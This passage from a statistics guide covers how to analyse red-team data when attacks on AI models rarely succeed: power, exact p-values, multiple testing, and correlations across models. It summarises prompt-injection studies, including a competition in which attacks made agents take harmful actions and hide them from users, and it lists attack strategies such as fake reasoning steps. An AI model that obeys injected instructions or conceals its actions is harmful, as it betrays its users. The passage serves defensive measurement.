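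The formula also assumes that the estimated AUC is normally distributed, which is doubtful with fewer than about ten successes. The figure of eight in the table is therefore only a rough guide.

In all of these cases a simulation is safer, and it takes only a few lines of code. The researcher chooses how the predictor is distributed among failures and among successes, then draws a dataset of the planned size and applies the planned test several thousand times, with a new dataset each time. The share of significant results estimates the power. The simulation should also draw the outcomes at random, so that the number of successes varies as it would in a real study.

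### Adding failures does not help much

Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, examined what happens when a dataset grows but the number of successes does not. In their first experiment, the predictor is normally distributed and averages 0.2 standard deviations higher for successes, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.56. They kept 100 successes and added failures to raise the total from 200 observations to 2,000. The Pearson and Kendall correlations shrank toward zero, and power leveled off well below 100%. When they instead kept successes at half of the data, the correlations stayed the same and power rose close to 100%.

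Noether's formula predicts this pattern. With 100 successes, it gives a power of 28% at 200 observations and 48% at 2,000, and adding more failures would never raise the power above 50%. If 1,000 of the 2,000 observations are successes, the formula gives a power of 99%.

Their later simulations, which allow a closer check, use two groups that differ by 0.3 standard deviations (an AUC of 0.58), and each simulated figure comes from 1,000 datasets. The test used Kendall's coefficient, which for a binary outcome ranks datasets of the same size and success count in the same order as Spearman's does.

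| Successes | Observations | Simulated power | Noether's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 31% | 31% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 54% | 52% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 55% | 54% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 84% | 83% |

With 50 successes, increasing the number of observations from 1,000 to 20,000 raised power by about one percentage point, while doubling the number of successes raised it by almost 30. The close agreement also suggests that Noether's formula is accurate for modest associations with 50 or more successes.

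Huang and colleagues prove a general version of the result. As successes become more numerous but make up a vanishing share of the data, √n1 times the estimated 2A − 1 approaches a normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1/3 if there is no association. The standard error of 2A − 1 is then about 1/√(3n1), which does not depend on the total number of attempts. They prove similar results for other measures of association, including some that detect relationships a rank correlation would miss. These results all hold in the limit of many successes, so they do not justify relying on a normal approximation with only four.

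Extra attempts are useful when they produce more successes. At a constant success rate, doubling the attempts doubles the expected number of successes. But 10,000 extra runs against a much better-defended model would almost never succeed, so they would make a dataset look impressive while adding hardly any power.

### Measuring a predictor on a sample of the failures

Since most failures add little information, a researcher can leave most of them out. Huang and colleagues keep every success and draw a random sample of s failures per success. In their theorem, the variance of the estimated 2A − 1 is then (1 + 1/s)/(3n1), compared with 1/(3n1) for the full data. Keeping one failure per success therefore retains half the information, keeping five retains 83%, and keeping ten retains 91%.

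In a simulation with 100 successes among 100,000 observations, the full data gave a power of 83%. A sample with five failures per success gave 77%, one with ten gave 79%, and one with 20 gave about 82%. In a dataset of mutations in the cancer-related gene p53, with 143 positive cases and 16,449 negative ones, a sample with five negatives per positive led to the same conclusions as the full data and took about 0.2% of the computing time.

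Huang and colleagues wanted to save computation, but a red team would save more on measurement. Prompt length takes almost no time to compute, so a study of length should use every failure. Other predictors take much longer to measure, such as a human rating of how believable a prompt's cover story is. Suppose a team has 20 successes in 20,000 attempts, all with different prompts, and each rating takes five minutes. Rating every prompt would take nearly 1,700 hours. Rating the 20 successes and 100 randomly chosen failures would take 10 hours and give about the power of 17 successes with every failure rated, which is just enough to detect an AUC of 0.7.

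The sample of failures has to be random. If the team picked failures that looked interesting, or only those from the last week, the comparison would be biased. The raters also should not know which prompts succeeded.

AUC can be interpreted the same way in such a sample, but Spearman's coefficient cannot, because it depends on the success rate. With five failures per success, the success rate in the sample is one in six, and an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.45 instead of 0.12. Researchers who use this design should report the AUC and take the success rate from the full set of attempts.

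### Fixing the attempts or fixing the successes

A team can choose the number of attempts but not the number of successes, and the table of required successes does not account for this. At a true success rate of 1%, 1,700 attempts yield 17 successes on average, but only just over half of such studies get 17 or more. Power averaged over all such studies is still close to 80%, but a study that gets only 12 successes has about 67% power to detect an AUC of 0.7.

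To be 90% sure of at least 17 successes, a team must plan enough attempts to expect about 23, which means 2,300 attempts at a 1% success rate. For the same confidence, it must expect 77 successes to get at least 66, and 12 to get at least eight. The safety margin is proportionally larger for small targets because small counts vary more relative to their size.

These margins depend on knowing the success rate, and the team usually has only a rough estimate. If the 400-attempt study served as a pilot, its 95% interval for the success rate would be 0.27% to 2.54%, so reaching 23 expected successes could take anywhere from about 900 to 8,400 attempts.

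A team can instead keep making attempts until a set number have succeeded. If it stops at its 17th success, it will have the planned power even if it guessed the rate wrong, but it can't know in advance how many attempts it will need. At a rate of 1%, it will need 1,700 attempts on average, with an 80% chance of needing between about 1,200 and 2,250. If the true rate is 0.5%, the average doubles to 3,400. At that rate, a fixed plan of 2,300 attempts would produce only 11 or 12 successes on average.

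Under this stopping rule the last attempt is always a success, so dividing successes by attempts overstates the rate on average, by about 6% for a target of 17 successes and by about a third for a target of four. Subtracting one from both numbers removes the bias, so 17 successes in 1,700 attempts give an estimate of 16/1,699, or 0.94%.

The order of the attempts also matters. If the team writes longer prompts as it goes, the final success will tend to be a long prompt simply because it came last. Writing all the prompts beforehand and running them in random order avoids this.

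The main drawback of a fixed success count is that the number of attempts has no limit. At 0.05%, the rate OpenAI reported for direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, 17 successes would take 34,000 attempts on average, and a study of a system that never fails would never end. A sensible plan therefore also sets a maximum number of attempts. A team that reaches the maximum first can still report an interval for the rate, or the upper bound from the rule of three if no attempt succeeded, but it will probably learn little about predictors.

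Stopping at a fixed number of successes is different from stopping once the p-value falls below 0.05. Checking the p-value repeatedly and stopping at that threshold produces far too many false positives, so teams that want to look early need stricter thresholds for each look. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* extends the planning method of Happ and colleagues to studies with several looks scheduled in advance. When successes are rare, it makes sense to schedule those looks by the number of successes, for example after the 10th and the 20th, because the number of attempts is a poor guide to how much information the data contain.

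## P-values and chance findings when only a few attacks succeed

Common statistical software calculates the p-value of a Spearman correlation with a formula that works well when many attacks succeed. With two successes, the resulting p-value can be almost 40 times too large, and for rare features of an attack it can be far too small. Calculating the exact p-value only requires counting, which a reader can do by hand when there are one or two successes.

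### One success among 100 attempts

Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts with prompts of different lengths, and one succeeds. If length is unrelated to success, the successful prompt is equally likely to have any of the 100 length ranks. Spearman's coefficient therefore has 100 equally spaced possible values, from −0.17 if the shortest prompt succeeded to 0.17 if the longest did. In the null distribution, which gives the probability of each possible result when there is no association, each value has a probability of 1%.

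If the longest prompt succeeded, only one other possible result gives a coefficient as far from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 0.02. It is 0.04 for the second-longest prompt and 0.06 for the third-longest. This permutation test compares the observed coefficient with the values it takes when the outcomes are reshuffled among the attempts, and it is exact when it covers every possible arrangement.

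Most software instead converts the coefficient r into

t = r × √((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

and looks up the p-value in Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is close to a bell curve for 100 attempts. When the longest prompt succeeds, t is 1.73 and the p-value is 0.086. By this method the most extreme result possible is not significant.

With one success in n attempts, the largest possible r² is 3/(n + 1). Putting this into the formula for t gives √3 for any n, so more failures do not raise the largest possible t. If only the longest of 10,000 prompts succeeds, the t approximation gives a p-value of 0.083 and the exact test gives 0.0002. The approximation fails because the null distribution is flat and ends √3 standard deviations from its center, while a bell curve has about 8% of its area beyond that distance.

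### Two successes, and features that are also rare

If 2 of 100 attempts succeed, the successes can fall on 4,950 different pairs of prompt-length ranks. The two most extreme pairs are the two longest prompts and the two shortest, so the smallest possible exact p-value is 2/4,950, or 0.0004. The smallest p-value the t approximation can give in this case is 0.015.

| Successes in 100 attempts | Largest coefficient | Lowest p-value, t approximation | Lowest p-value, exact |
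|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.086 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.015 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.0028 | 0.00001 |

The approximation is more accurate near the usual threshold of 0.05. When there is no association, it produces significant results 4.0% of the time with two successes and 4.7% with three, close to the intended 5%. In the study with four successes in 400 attempts, the exact p-value is 0.012 and the approximation gives 0.017. The errors are largest for very small p-values, which matter when a team tests many predictors.

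For a yes-or-no feature, the approximation can make the p-value too small, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose only two of 400 prompts use some unusual encoding, and one of the four successes is among them. Phi is 0.35, and the t approximation gives a p-value below one in a billion. But if the four successes were distributed at random, at least one would be an encoded prompt 2% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.02. A team that relied on the approximation would report overwhelming evidence for an association that depends on one successful prompt.

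Four successes in 400 attempts can be arranged in about a billion ways, so software usually draws a random sample of reshuffles. If k of m reshuffles are at least as extreme as the observed result, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). With 9,999 reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

The exact p-value calculation treats every attempt as equally likely to be the one that succeeded, which is wrong if some attempts repeat the same prompt. It also tests whether the successes look like a random draw from all attempts, which is not quite the same as testing whether the AUC is 0.5. Suppose half of all successful prompts are extremely long and half are extremely short. The AUC is 0.5, but two successes will both fall at the same end half the time and can then give an exact p-value of 0.0004. A researcher could correctly conclude from this that success depends on length, but not that longer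 prompts succeed more often.

### What SciPy, R and SAS calculate by default

SciPy's documentation describes the p-value from its Spearman function as accurate only for samples of more than 500 observations and suggests a permutation test for smaller ones. In its six-pair example, the default p-value is 0.072 and the exact one is 0.103. When successes are rare, the default p-value can be inaccurate even with more than 500 observations, as the case of one success in 10,000 attempts shows.

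R's correlation test has an option for exact p-values. The R Project's *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples* describes a method that is exact for fewer than 10 observations and uses a more refined approximation for larger samples. But a success-or-failure outcome always contains ties, and in a 2016 version of the R Project's source code, ties trigger a warning that R cannot compute an exact p-value. The function then uses the t approximation. Fred Hutch's *cor_test* (2024), the documentation of a cancer research center's add-on for R, calls this switch "especially troubling with small sample sizes" and uses random reshuffles instead. Exact p-values are still possible with ties, since one can count the arrangements of tied data just as well, although *cor_test* states that no exact method is possible.

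The standard correlation procedure in SAS uses midranks and the same t formula, according to SAS's *Spearman Rank-Order Correlation*. The FREQ procedure can also run an exact test of the Spearman coefficient, but only on request, according to SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*.

The Mann-Whitney test, or Wilcoxon rank-sum test, can also give an exact p-value. It compares the ranks of successes and failures. For a binary outcome, its permutation distribution is the same as that of Spearman's coefficient, because both depend only on the ranks of the successes. SciPy's version is exact by default if one group has at most eight values and there are no ties. R's version is exact by default only for samples of fewer than 50 values.

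| Function | Default method | p-value if the longest of 100 prompts is the only success |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy, `spearmanr` | t approximation | 0.086 |
| R, `cor.test` (Spearman) | t approximation, with a warning | 0.086 |
| SAS, `PROC CORR` | t approximation | 0.086 |
| SciPy, `mannwhitneyu` | Exact | 0.02 |
| R, `wilcox.test` | Normal approximation | 0.09 |

R users can request an exact version of the Wilcoxon test. *Errors in wilcox family functions*, a message to R's developer mailing list, reported that the normal approximation returned "very distorted p-values", especially in the tails. In September 2025, the R Project (2025) announced that the test can perform exact inference with ties and can add correction terms to the approximation. Ties are common in red-team predictors such as the number of turns in a conversation. SciPy's exact method does not correct for ties, so a permutation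 test is safer for SciPy users when ties occur.

### The right spread but the wrong shape

Pohle and colleagues derived the large-sample standard error of each coefficient when the two variables are independent. For the midrank coefficient, it is 1/√n regardless of ties. The t approximation therefore has about the right spread even when successes are rare, but its shape is wrong because the coefficient's distribution becomes bell-shaped only as the number of successes grows.

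For Spearman's coefficient without tie correction, the variance is smaller by the factor

(1 − ζ₂(X)) × (1 − ζ₂(Y))

where ζ₂ is the probability that three randomly chosen observations share the same value. For a predictor without ties ζ₂ is 0. For a binary outcome it is p³ + (1 − p)³, so the factor is 3p(1 − p), or about 0.03 at a success rate of 1%. A researcher who tests the uncorrected coefficient with the textbook standard error of 1/√n uses a value almost six times too large. In the running example this mistake turns a p-value of 0.017 into 0.68.

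Even moderate ties can change a conclusion. Pohle and colleagues analyze counts of two plant species in 100 plots of rain forest in Trinidad, many of which held few or no plants of a species. The uncorrected coefficient is 0.183. Its p-value would be 0.07 with the textbook standard error of 0.1, but it is 0.027 with the corrected variance. The midrank coefficient of 0.222 has the same p-value of 0.027.

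### Why bootstrap intervals fail

To calculate a bootstrap interval, a researcher resamples the observed data many times with replacement, calculates the coefficient for each resample, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This method does not assume a bell curve, but a few successes are too little data to produce a reliable interval.

If one of 100 attempts succeeded, a resample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no successes. The outcome is then constant, so the Spearman coefficient is undefined. With four successes in 400 attempts, this happens in 1.8% of resamples.

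Dropping the resamples with an undefined AUC makes the interval far too narrow, because every remaining resample contains copies of the same successful prompt. If that prompt was the longest, the AUC is 1 in all of them, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. If it was longer than 90% of the failed prompts, the interval runs from roughly 0.84 to 0.96, which reflects only the variation among the failures. Setting the undefined values to zero is no better, because over a third of the results would then be zero and the interval would always include zero.

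One success gives little information about the AUC, even if that prompt is longer than every failed prompt. Suppose each successful prompt is longer than every failed prompt with probability A and shorter than every failed prompt otherwise, so the AUC is A. If A were only 0.025, a single success would still rank above every failure 2.5% of the time. A 95% interval that makes no assumption about how the successes are distributed would therefore run from 0.025 to 1. By the same reasoning, the lower limit is 0.40 when four successes all rank above every failure, and 0.69 when ten do. Narrower intervals require assumptions about where unobserved successes would fall.

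### Significant results overstate the association

With five successes and many failures, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.13 if there is no association, so only estimates of at least about 0.75 or at most about 0.25 can be significant. If the true AUC is 0.6, the study will therefore either miss the association or overstate it.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) named two ways a significant estimate can mislead: it can have the wrong sign (a Type S error) or the wrong magnitude (a Type M error). They measure Type M error by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. For estimates that follow a bell curve, the Type S error rate and the exaggeration ratio depend only on how many standard errors the true effect is from zero. The next table applies their calculation to a true AUC of 0.6,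 which is an effect of 0.2 when measured as 2 × AUC − 1.

| Successes | Smallest significant AUC above 0.5 | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 12% | 3.2 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 19% | 2.3 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 34% | 1.7 | Under 0.1% |
| 66 | 0.57 | 80% | 1.1 | Almost none |

With five successes, the significant AUC estimates average a little over 0.8 when the true AUC is 0.6. Sign errors are rare at this effect size but become common for weaker associations. If the true AUC is 0.55, five successes give a power of 7% and an exaggeration ratio of about six, and one in seven significant results has the wrong sign. This fits Gelman and Carlin's general finding that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and sign errors when it falls below 10%.

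Their main example shows that a large sample does not prevent misleading significant results. A 2007 study of 2,972 Americans found that 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so only a difference of at least 6.5 points could have been significant, while other research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference was well under one point. Even if the true difference were one point, a significant estimate would on average be eight times too large and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant estimate would on average be 25 times too large and would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

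The calculation needs a plausible true effect size, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study. Using the study's own estimate would be circular, because that estimate is too large in the cases the calculation is meant to detect. For a red team, the best outside evidence is often an earlier test of the same predictor against a weaker model, where many attacks succeeded. The predictor may work differently against the stronger model, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several effect sizes, as Gelman and Carlin do.

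*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and are mainly useful for teaching. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size, and reporting either a bias-adjusted estimate or the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could have been significant. A red team can calculate the critical effect size without guessing the true effect. If a report gives an AUC of 0.78 from five successes and notes that nothing below 0.75 could have been significant, readers have good reason to expect a smaller value in a larger study.

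### Testing many predictors at once

Red-team logs make it easy to test many predictors, such as prompt length, number of turns, language, time of day, and the presence of role-play. Even if none of them is related to success, each test has about a 5% chance of a p-value under 0.05. With 12 independent predictors, the chance that all 12 p-values stay above 0.05 is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of at least one false finding is 46%. Selecting the predictor with the largest estimate also exaggerates the effect further, because that estimate is likely to be large partly by chance.

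The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 12 predictors, a p-value has to be no higher than 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real associations. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

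A team that only wants a list of leads may accept a few false ones. It can instead use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false leads on the list. The method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/12, and accepts the k predictors with the smallest p-values. Its standard guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence.

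The difference between exact and approximate p-values matters at these thresholds. With two successes in 100 attempts, the t approximation cannot give a p-value below 0.015, so no predictor could pass the Bonferroni threshold, while the exact test can reach 0.0004. The stricter threshold also lowers power and makes significant estimates more exaggerated. Detecting an AUC of 0.7 with 80% power takes about 29 successes instead of 17, and with five successes only an estimated AUC of about 0.85 or more can pass.

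Predictors in red-team data often overlap. Long prompts tend to contain more instructions and more examples, so a single unusual success can make several related predictors look significant together. Bonferroni remains valid in this case but is stricter than necessary. A permutation test can take the overlap into account:

1. Calculate the exact p-value of every predictor and note the smallest.
2. Reshuffle the outcomes among the attempts, keeping each attempt's predictors together.
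3. Recalculate all the p-values and note the smallest again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The adjusted p-value is the share of reshuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the original one.

A single success in 100 attempts is weak evidence when a team tests 12 unrelated predictors. Each predictor has one attempt at the top of its ranking and one at the bottom, so about 21 or 22 of the attempts will be at an extreme on at least one predictor. When the successful attempt tops one ranking, the exact p-value is 0.02 if the team tested only that predictor, but this procedure gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.21 if the team tested all 12.

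The number of tests includes those the team ran but did not report. If researchers tried three judges and two definitions of prompt length, they had six chances to find a significant result for length alone. Choosing the main predictor before seeing the outcomes avoids this problem for that predictor, and researchers can report the others separately as exploratory results.

### What a non-significant result means

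With five successes and a true AUC of 0.6, 88% of studies find no significant association. A non-significant result is therefore likely whether or not the association exists, and is weak evidence either way. SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* states more generally that the test does not provide evidence for the null hypothesis, and that a small p-value is not evidence of a large effect.

A team that wants to show that a predictor does not matter has to choose a range of associations it would ignore, such as AUCs between 0.4 and 0.6. It can run two one-sided tests, one against 0.4 and one against 0.6, and claim a negligible association only if both are significant. If the true AUC is 0.5, this procedure has 80% power with about 71 successes. Detecting an association at the edge of the range takes about as many, 66.

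Some researchers explain a non-significant result by calculating the study's power from its own effect estimate. Gelman and Carlin agree with critics that this is often used as an excuse. The calculation also adds no information, because an estimate close to zero always implies low power. Calculating power for an effect size chosen from outside evidence is informative, and so is listing the AUCs that the data cannot rule out.

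If a feature of the attacks is significantly associated with success against one model but not another, that does not show that the models differ. Anthropic's browser-use tests produced about 406 successes against Claude Opus 4.8 and 48 against Claude Opus 5. If a feature had an AUC of 0.6 against both models and the attempts were independent, the association would almost certainly be significant for Opus 4.8 but would have only a 65% chance of being significant for Opus 5. Showing that the models differ requires a test of the difference between the two AUCs.

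### Leaving out one success at a time

One can check how much a result depends on single successes by calculating, for each success, the share of failures with a lower predictor value. The AUC is the average of these shares, so each of the n1 successes has a weight of 1/n1. If one success moves from above every failure to below every failure, its share falls from 1 to 0 and the AUC falls by 1/n1, which is 0.2 with five successes and 0.01 with 100. Moving one of the n0 failures from one end of the ranking to the other changes the AUC by only 1/n0, so the check can ignore individual failures.

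When successes are rare, the standard error under no association is about 1/√(12 × n1), where n1 is the number of successes. The largest shift from one success is √(12/n1) standard errors, which equals one standard error with 12 successes and more with fewer.

To run the check, a researcher removes each success in turn, recalculates the AUC and exact p-value, and reports the range. Removing a success changes the AUC by (A − s)/(n1 − 1), where s is the share of failures ranked below that success. Suppose five successful prompts are longer than 99%, 97%, 94%, 90% and 10% of a large number of failed ones. The AUC is 0.78 and the exact p-value is 0.027. Without the shortest successful prompt, the AUC rises to 0.95 and the p-value falls to about 0.0001. Without the longest, the AUC falls to 0.73 and the p-value rises to 0.12. Removing any one of the four long prompts makes the result non-significant.

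Many real associations will also fail this check, because removing one of five successes removes a fifth of the information. The check is most useful for deciding what to examine next. In this example, the team should reread the transcript of the short prompt, which may have succeeded in a different way, and confirm that the judge was right about all five successes.

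## Correlating success rates across models, attacks or prompts

Pooling attempts into one success rate per model, attack or prompt makes a result less dependent on single successes, but the sample size is then only the number of groups. Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], gives a quick idea of how precise a correlation between groups is. With k groups, z has a standard error of about 1/√(k − 3), or slightly more for Spearman's coefficient. The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. For 80% power, the true z must be 2.80 standard errors from zero, which gives these limits:

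| Groups | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 13 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.28 |

A red team can write 100 prompts but can rarely test 100 models, so studies that compare models can usually detect only strong associations. The limits also assume that the team knows each group's true rate, which is doubtful when success rates are low.

### When most models have no successes

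Suppose ten models are tested and attacks succeed against only one, so the other nine tie at a success rate of zero. The Spearman correlation between capability and attack success rate then depends only on the capability rank of the one vulnerable model. It is 0.52 if that model is the most capable, 0.41 if it is the second most capable, −0.41 if it is the second least capable, and −0.52 if it is the least capable. If capability and vulnerability are unrelated, each rank is equally likely, so the coefficient is at least 0.4 in absolute value 40% of the time.

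The correlation of 0.52, which many readers would call moderate, has an exact p-value of 0.20 because two of the ten possible ranks give a result that extreme. No outcome of this study could be statistically significant. The t approximation used by most software gives a p-value of 0.12, which is too low.

The largest possible Spearman coefficient rises quickly as more models have successes. If t of the k models tie at zero and the others all have different rates, it is √(1 − (t³ − t)/(k³ − k)).

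| Models with any success, out of ten | Ceiling | Lowest possible exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.00007 |

Running more attempts per model helps by breaking these ties and reducing the noise in each rate. Two models with no successes in 100 attempts may have true rates of 0.05% and 1%, and enough further attempts would separate them. More attempts cannot remove the ties in an attempt-level analysis, where each attempt can only succeed or fail.

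### How noise in the rates weakens a correlation

A measured success rate is the true rate plus sampling noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured rates that reflects real differences between groups. We can calculate it if the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is μ = a/(a + b) and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). With m attempts per group, the noise in a measured rate has an average variance of μ(1 − μ)(a + b)/[(a + b + 1)m], which is (a + b)/m times the variance of the true rates. Reliability is therefore

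1 / (1 + (a + b)/m) = m/(m + a + b)

The noise makes the measured rates more variable but does not change their average covariance with the predictor. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and the noise multiplies the standard deviation of the rates by 1/√reliability. The expected correlation is therefore about √reliability times the correlation with the true rates. Statisticians call this attenuation.

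If the mean rate is 1% and a + b is 50, half of the models have true rates below 0.46%, and one in 20 has a true rate above 3.8%. The last column of the table gives the approximate Spearman correlation that a predictor would achieve across many models if it ranked their true rates perfectly.

| Attempts per model | Reliability | √reliability | Models with no successes | Spearman for a perfect predictor |
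|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 91% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 57% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 22% | 0.95 |

If the true correlation is 0.6, the measured Pearson correlation should average about 0.24 with 10 attempts per model and 0.49 with 100.

The square-root rule applies to Pearson's coefficient. Spearman's coefficient shrinks more in this example because most of the true rates lie close together near zero, where noise easily changes their order. Suppose two models have true rates of 0.2% and 0.4%, and a team makes 500 attempts against each. The measured rates will be in the right order about 61% of the time, tied 21%, and in the wrong order 18%. A reversal like this barely affects Pearson's coefficient, which depends mostly on the few models with high rates, but in Spearman's coefficient it counts as much as a reversal of any other two neighboring models.

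A researcher can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by √reliability. Like dividing by the ceiling, this also enlarges the standard error, so it does not make a result more significant. The researcher must also estimate the reliability, and that estimate is imprecise with 10 or 20 groups. A hierarchical model estimates the spread of the true rates and the correlation together.

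When the total number of attempts is fixed, adding groups usually raises power more than adding attempts per group. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the total is 10,000 attempts. Ten groups of 1,000 attempts give about 29% power, while a hundred groups of 100 give about 99%, even though each group's rate is much noisier. With one attempt per group, the study becomes an attempt-level analysis. Reliability then falls to 1/51 in the example above, so even a perfect predictor has an expected Pearson correlation of only 0.14.

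### A capability correlation from 13 models

Dziemian and colleagues describe a prompt-injection competition with many attempts but few models. Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and with British and US government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had the agent use tools such as email or shopping functions, 15 had it write code, and 8 had it operate a computer through its screen.

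To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the agent's final reply. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and unsubmitted attempts counted as failures.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% in about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% in about 19,600. Rates based on this many attempts contain little sampling noise compared with the gaps between models. If the attempts were independent, reliability would be close to 1. (They were not quite independent, since participants spread their effort unevenly and reused attacks.)

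Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31 (p = 0.3). Fisher's transformation gives z = −0.32, with a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.316. The 95% interval for z is −0.94 to 0.30, which corresponds to correlations from −0.74 to 0.29.

The paper's abstract calls this a weak correlation, which is accurate only as a description of these 13 models. The interval includes a strong tendency for more capable models to be safer, no relationship, and a modest tendency for them to be less safe. With 13 models, a study has 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.71 or stronger. If the true correlation were −0.31, the power would be about 17%, and a study would need about 80 models to reach 80% power.

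Even this interval may be too narrow. The 13 models come from nine developers, and models from the same developer share much of their training. If they counted as only nine independent data points, the interval would run from −0.81 to 0.45. The estimate also depends heavily on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is highly capable and has by far the highest attack success rate. Without it, the correlation would be more strongly negative.

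The testing conditions also varied between models. Three could not process images, so they skipped the computer-use scenarios. GPT-5.1 joined halfway through. The organizers turned off extended reasoning for most of the models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's overall success rate also depends on which scenarios it was tested in. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer-use scenarios but 8.9% in tool-use scenarios. With hundreds of models, such differences might average out, but with 13 they can easily change the correlation.

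### Three ordered models from one family

Dziemian and colleagues also point out that attacks succeeded less often against Anthropic's more capable models. The rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three they tested, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Three models can come in six orders, so this one would occur one time in six even if capability had nothing to do with robustness. Amazon's two models follow the same pattern, which would happen by chance half the time. Both families would therefore follow it by chance one time in 12, and Dziemian and colleagues noticed the pattern after seeing the results.

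The difference between Opus and Haiku is probably real, because each rate comes from thousands of attempts. But we can't tell from these models why they differ, because a developer's larger model may also have had more safety training or more recent training data. The paper claims only that capability "might correlate with robustness" within families.

They conclude more broadly that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond but have attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. This comparison shows that capability alone does not determine robustness. But six of the nine developers have only one model in the competition, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the developer from that of the individual model.

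### Attack strategies as groups

Dziemian and colleagues also used language models to sort the competition's attacks into 27 strategies, such as planting fake reasoning steps or claiming an emergency. Success rates by strategy ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%, and 24 of the 27 were at least 3.0%.

Noise is a bigger problem in this comparison because the true differences are small and some strategies are uncommon. Excessive repetition, for example, succeeded in 3.5% of about 2,300 attempts. The standard error of that rate is about 0.4 percentage points, roughly as large as the typical difference between strategies, so its rank is mostly due to chance. The rates of strategies with 100,000 attempts are much more precise.

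The groups also overlap, because the average attempt used about four strategies. One successful attack can raise the success rate of every strategy it used. A correlation across the 27 strategies, for instance between how common a strategy is and how often it succeeds, would therefore have fewer than 27 independent data points.

### Run length predicts success across models but not within them

A real correlation between groups can also mislead, because it may not hold within any of them. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and 56 injection attacks. The agent issues one command at a time in an isolated environment, and the attack text appears in a file, a file name or a command's output. They tested 19 models in 26,220 runs without defenses. Attacks succeeded far more often than in Gray Swan's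 competition, with success rates per model ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%, as scored by a language-model judge.

Models that took more steps on the same tasks without an attack had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. But when Nguyen and colleagues subtracted each model's average and compared runs of the same model, the correlation was about 0.00. The correlation across models is therefore weak evidence that a long run gives an injection more chances to work, or that limiting the number of steps would make agents safer.

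Both results can hold at once. In a hypothetical example, three models each do 1,000 runs, and within each model the short and long runs succeed equally often.

| Model | Average run length | Success rate, shorter runs | Success rate, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 steps | 5% | 5% |
| B | 16 steps | 15% | 15% |
| C | 24 steps | 25% | 25% |

The correlation between the three average lengths and the three success rates is 1, and the correlation within each model is 0. If the lengths within each model have a standard deviation of five steps, pooling all 3,000 runs gives a correlation of 0.18. Averaging produces the perfect correlation by removing all the variation between runs of the same model, which includes most of the variation in success. This leaves only the differences between models, which may have many causes. For example, a model that reads every file it finds and takes instructions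 in them seriously would have longer runs and more successful attacks, but stopping it after ten steps might not make it safer.

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individual cases from a correlation between groups. Nguyen and colleagues avoid it and state that their results do not show what would happen if agents took fewer steps.

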